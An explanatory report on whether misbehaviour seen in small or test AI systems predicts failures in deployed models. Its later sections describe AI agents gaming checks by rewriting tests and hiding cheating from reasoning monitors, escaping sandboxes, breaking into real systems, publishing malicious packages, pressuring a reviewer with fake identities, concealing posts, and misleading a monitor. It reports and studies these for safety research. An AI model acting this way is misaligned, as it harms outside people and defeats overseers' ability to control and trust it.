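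The models failed partly because they often ignored an instruction. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and both the researchers and the models were told not to focus on how well it did so. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. An error this consistent may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement.

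The experts' preferences are also an uncertain standard. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussing them and leaving out less confident ratings raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only large differences in score raised it further. If a model disagreed with the experts but was right about which project would succeed, TASTE would count that as an error. TasteVal avoids this problem because somebody runs the experiments, but this also means it can't cover questions that take years to answer.

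### Choosing the question

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) made a similar comparison in political science. They had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders then compared these proposals with summaries of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but from January 2026 they preferred those of nearly every new leading model. They still mostly considered Snyder's research questions more valuable.

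In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the fields' broad directions but were much further from the specific approaches that researchers took. The test measures resemblance to published work, so a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

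The human graders in Hall and Myers's study did not consistently agree about which questions were valuable. If experts have no shared standard, developers have no clear target for training, and forecasters have no score to extrapolate. The mathematical proofs of 2026 did not depend on such judgement. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, so the AI did not have to choose the question.

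## Misbehaviour in small models and in deployed systems

Developers can train a model on proofs and programs because a computer can check the results, but a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the work. Researchers saw this kind of reward hacking in small game-playing agents years before they saw it in language models. If failures in small systems give useful warning, those early cases should have helped developers foresee the failures of 2025 and 2026, when AI agents cheated on tests and attacked real computer systems.

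### Reward hacking in simple agents

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a program can calculate, and this is usually only a proxy for what the designer wants. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) lists early cases in which agents pursued the proxy instead. In several Atari games, agents went in circles to collect the same small reward repeatedly. In a 2017 experiment that Paul Christiano helped to run, an agent playing Pong learned to keep the ball in play instead of winning the point.

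Pan and colleagues then tested how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored each agent by both the flawed reward and the true one. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five it fell abruptly, at a size where the agents began to behave quite differently.

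Agents of different sizes controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents joined the traffic, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and kept it there. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres a second if nobody joins them, and all 21 travel at 27 if the car does. If the car stays on the slip road, the average speed of the 21 cars is 20 × 30/21, or 28.6 metres a second, so stopping earns a higher reward even though that car never completes its journey.

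The smaller agents' driving gave no sign of this, but a designer could have predicted it by doing the calculation, without training any agent. Checking whether the flawed reward and the true reward were positively correlated would have helped in this case, because they were not. In most of the other cases the two rewards were positively correlated, and some of those agents still learned to exploit the flaw.

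Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by measuring how differently they acted from a small agent that people had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task.

In Riverraid, larger agents generally did better by both measures. Abrupt falls occurred in four of the nine cases, but the researchers wrote the flawed rewards themselves, so this doesn't show how often such falls happen elsewhere. They concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to keep AI safe.

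### The same fault in language models

By 2025 language models were exploiting flawed tests too. Vaid cites studies in which coding agents wrote programs that just returned a test's expected answer, rewrote the test files, or exploited the code that graded their work. In one 2025 study, a second model could detect this by reading an agent's written reasoning. When the researchers also used the second model's findings in training, heavily trained agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

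The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked the machine they were running on. When AISI asked the models about this afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

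More capable models did not cheat more often in these tests. The apparent conflict with Pan's results may arise because Pan and colleagues compared agents with the same flawed reward, whereas AISI compared models that different companies had trained in different ways. AISI thinks the details of training, including training to behave well, strongly affect how much a model cheats.

The game-playing agents were therefore a good sign that more advanced systems would also exploit flawed rewards, but they were of little use for predicting how often a particular model would do so. They also didn't show how much damage might result, because an agent that circles for points in an Atari game can't hurt anyone.

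### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help whose code had undisclosed security holes. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave alarming answers, such as that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned.

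Experts whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this result. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues note this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where they produced the same effect in much smaller models. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. About 8% of answers were misaligned in a model with half a billion parameters, 9% in one with a billion, and up to 40% in larger ones. Many of the smallest model's answers were incoherent.

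The choice of training data mattered at least as much as size. Training on insecure code had produced misaligned answers only about 6% of the time in an open model with 32 billion parameters, less often than bad advice did in a model about a sixtieth as large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used the same three subjects and posed each of 168 questions on other topics eight times. It reported misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after medical training, 34.5% after financial and 27.3% after sports.

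Small models can therefore reproduce the effect, but researchers found it in a large model first. Anyone who had thought to try the experiment on a half-billion-parameter model would have found it there. However, the rate in that model would not have predicted the rate in GPT-4o well, particularly with different training data.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A fault can also show up just because more people use a model. Jones and colleagues forecast such faults from each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny.

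Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the most dangerous query by the same fraction.

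Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again for every further factor of ten:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability of a harmful answer to the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
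| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Someone running the small test would not have expected to see a harmful answer, but the forecast for a million queries includes a query that produces one about 7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some very large misses raised that average. Underestimates, which give developers false confidence, made up 34% of the method's forecasts and 72% of the simpler method's.

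They also forecast how likely a model was to choose options that increased its power or kept it running, under different instructions about its job. Their forecasts of the worst probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when none of the instructions in the small test made a bad choice more likely than a good one, but in those cases the average error was 14 points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18.

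The largest test of the method simulated 500,000 queries, so its accuracy for millions or billions is unknown. Its predictions depend on the shape of the tail of the distribution, which a small sample barely reaches. The method also assumes that later queries are of the same kind as those in the test, so it could miss a fault that appears only when users start giving the model a new sort of task.

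### Agents that copy one another

When agents can read one another's work, one failure can cause others, so counting queries is not enough. Cheating spread this way in Vaid's experiments, where 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated.

Testing a single agent with the teams' instructions would have revealed some of this cheating. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

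A safeguard that would have looked nearly perfect if tested alone also worked much less well in a team. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats also cheated, even though the cheat they saw was almost always labelled as rejected.

In the networks of 256 agents, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The 11% was about 21 of the 191 agents in each network whose behaviour Vaid had not fixed in advance. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so some of the cheating must have begun elsewhere. Seeing other agents fail honestly may have encouraged it. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Each agent in a network also saw the work of six others,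 so a team of seven was a reasonable small-scale test of the network.

The cheating in the networks did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But when individual agents each worked on two problems in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not.

These figures come mainly from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats. Results for one model may therefore be a poor predictor of how even a later model from the same company behaves.

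### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's.

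AISI had its own incident in July, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, which Christiano later discussed in Toronto, an agent submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

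UK AISI describes a similar but smaller event in an earlier test, which a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. AISI had published this account online at least a week before it detected the July incident. Both cases involved open internet access and a model that kept looking for a way through, and in some of the July runs the instructions wrongly implied that there was no legitimate solution. The earlier event was good evidence that models would go outside a test to finish a task, but not that they would try to deceive real people. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not review that judgement quickly enough.

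Anthropic had also reported milder forms of the same behaviour. One model had called price-fixing unethical and then justified doing it in a simulated business, and another had searched a computer's running processes for passwords. But the company's checks before release gave no warning of anything so severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

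Anthropic later found traces in Mythos 5's training as well. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by saying that the setting was simulated. The behaviour became less common as training went on, so even someone tracking it might have felt reassured. As with the xenon in the Oak Ridge reactor, it was much easier to find once people knew what to look for.

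Some tests were misleading about which models would misbehave elsewhere. In an earlier study, UK AISI gave models a task in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did, but it was the model that attacked the real company, in four separate runs. The tests measured different things, and a model that won't continue sabotage may still be careless about whose computer it is attacking.

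The number of runs was also a poor guide to the risk. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, and found incidents in six of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of AISI's test. A forecast based on the first rate would have been far too low for AISI's test because the models and conditions were different, and Jones's method does not cover such changes.

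In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that the year's incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. Monitoring would not have required predicting what the agents would do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

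### Simulating the incidents afterwards

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of them and tested eight models. One set of tests measured how often a model took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, when a cybersecurity task had no permitted solution. Another measured how often, during ordinary programming work, a model tried to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

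| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

If Anthropic had run the first set of tests earlier, it would have found the fault from the rates of 21% to 39% in the first four models, but those rates would not have led anyone to expect 82% from Mythos 5. Extrapolating from Mythos 5 would then have given estimates that were too high for its successors. The models also rank quite differently in the two columns, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence of a low rate on the other.

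The percentages are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they concluded that these settings were simulated.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training causes much of the difference between models. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat, and this version carried out a simulated attack on another AI company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did. This resembles emergent misalignment in small models, because training on one kind of bad behaviour led to another that was much more serious.

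### Whether remedies carry over

A remedy that works in a small model is useful only if it also works in the larger models that people use. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that did safety research at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Using small models let the agents try many ideas with little computing power. But these faults had already been identified and people knew how to measure them, which was not true of the behaviour behind the 2026 incidents.

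In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues studied how far remedies for misbehaviour generalise in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training it on cases that closely resembled the test also improved its test score, but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test could have chosen the remedy that didn't generalise.

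In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which showed that some kinds of training generalise much better than others. Poor generalisation from alignment training is more worrying given emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of bad examples can have very broad effects.

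Anthropic tested a remedy in a large model, Mythos 5. It had designed training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for admitting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with some of these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse in safety tests. Because the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs and employees found that version more useful, Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

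It later went back to a version from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of such tasks. This version averaged about 2.8 for twisting evidence to justify its actions, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The remedy worked in a very large model, at least in simulated tests. The original comparison was too noisy to show how much the remedy might help.

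A remedy can also stop working because the model's behaviour interferes with it. One of Anthropic's monitors reads an agent's actions and reasoning to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when it was given the actions without the reasoning.

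### Lessons for stronger systems

Anthropic regards the faults behind its incidents as more severe cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment, and thinks that current training methods can probably fix them. Mythos 5.1, which is more capable than Mythos 5, behaved better in both sets of simulated tests. This record fits well with Boaz Barak's expectation that people will have many chances to learn from accidents, since developers found a fault, studied it and reduced it without a catastrophe.

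The same assessment warns that testing is likely to get harder. Stronger models may recognise a test and behave better in it, or act in the world in ways too complicated to simulate. Yudkowsky goes further. He thinks methods developed on systems too weak to do fatal harm will have to work the first time on systems strong enough to do it. Steady improvement from one model to the next does not answer this objection, and behaviour can change abruptly, as it did in Pan's larger agents.

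How much the incidents reveal about real danger depends partly on whether the models took their surroundings to be real. In Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity tests, whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its reasoning treated the setting or the people in it as fake. If that reasoning was sincere, such tests may exaggerate how dangerous the model would be when it was clear that real people could get hurt.

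Other evidence suggests that when Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, this was often an excuse. When Anthropic replayed the most serious incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model calls its surroundings simulated. This is the reverse of the problem with Bob, the mock dictator, who might behave well in a test and badly once he had real power.

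The two sides' expectations differ most on concealment. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in its four incidents. In AISI's incident, an agent whose code had drawn public suspicion edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. That attempt failed, as Barak would expect of an AI that is still bad at deception. But investigators can count only the attempts they notice, so they can't tell from these cases how many agents hid their actions successfully.
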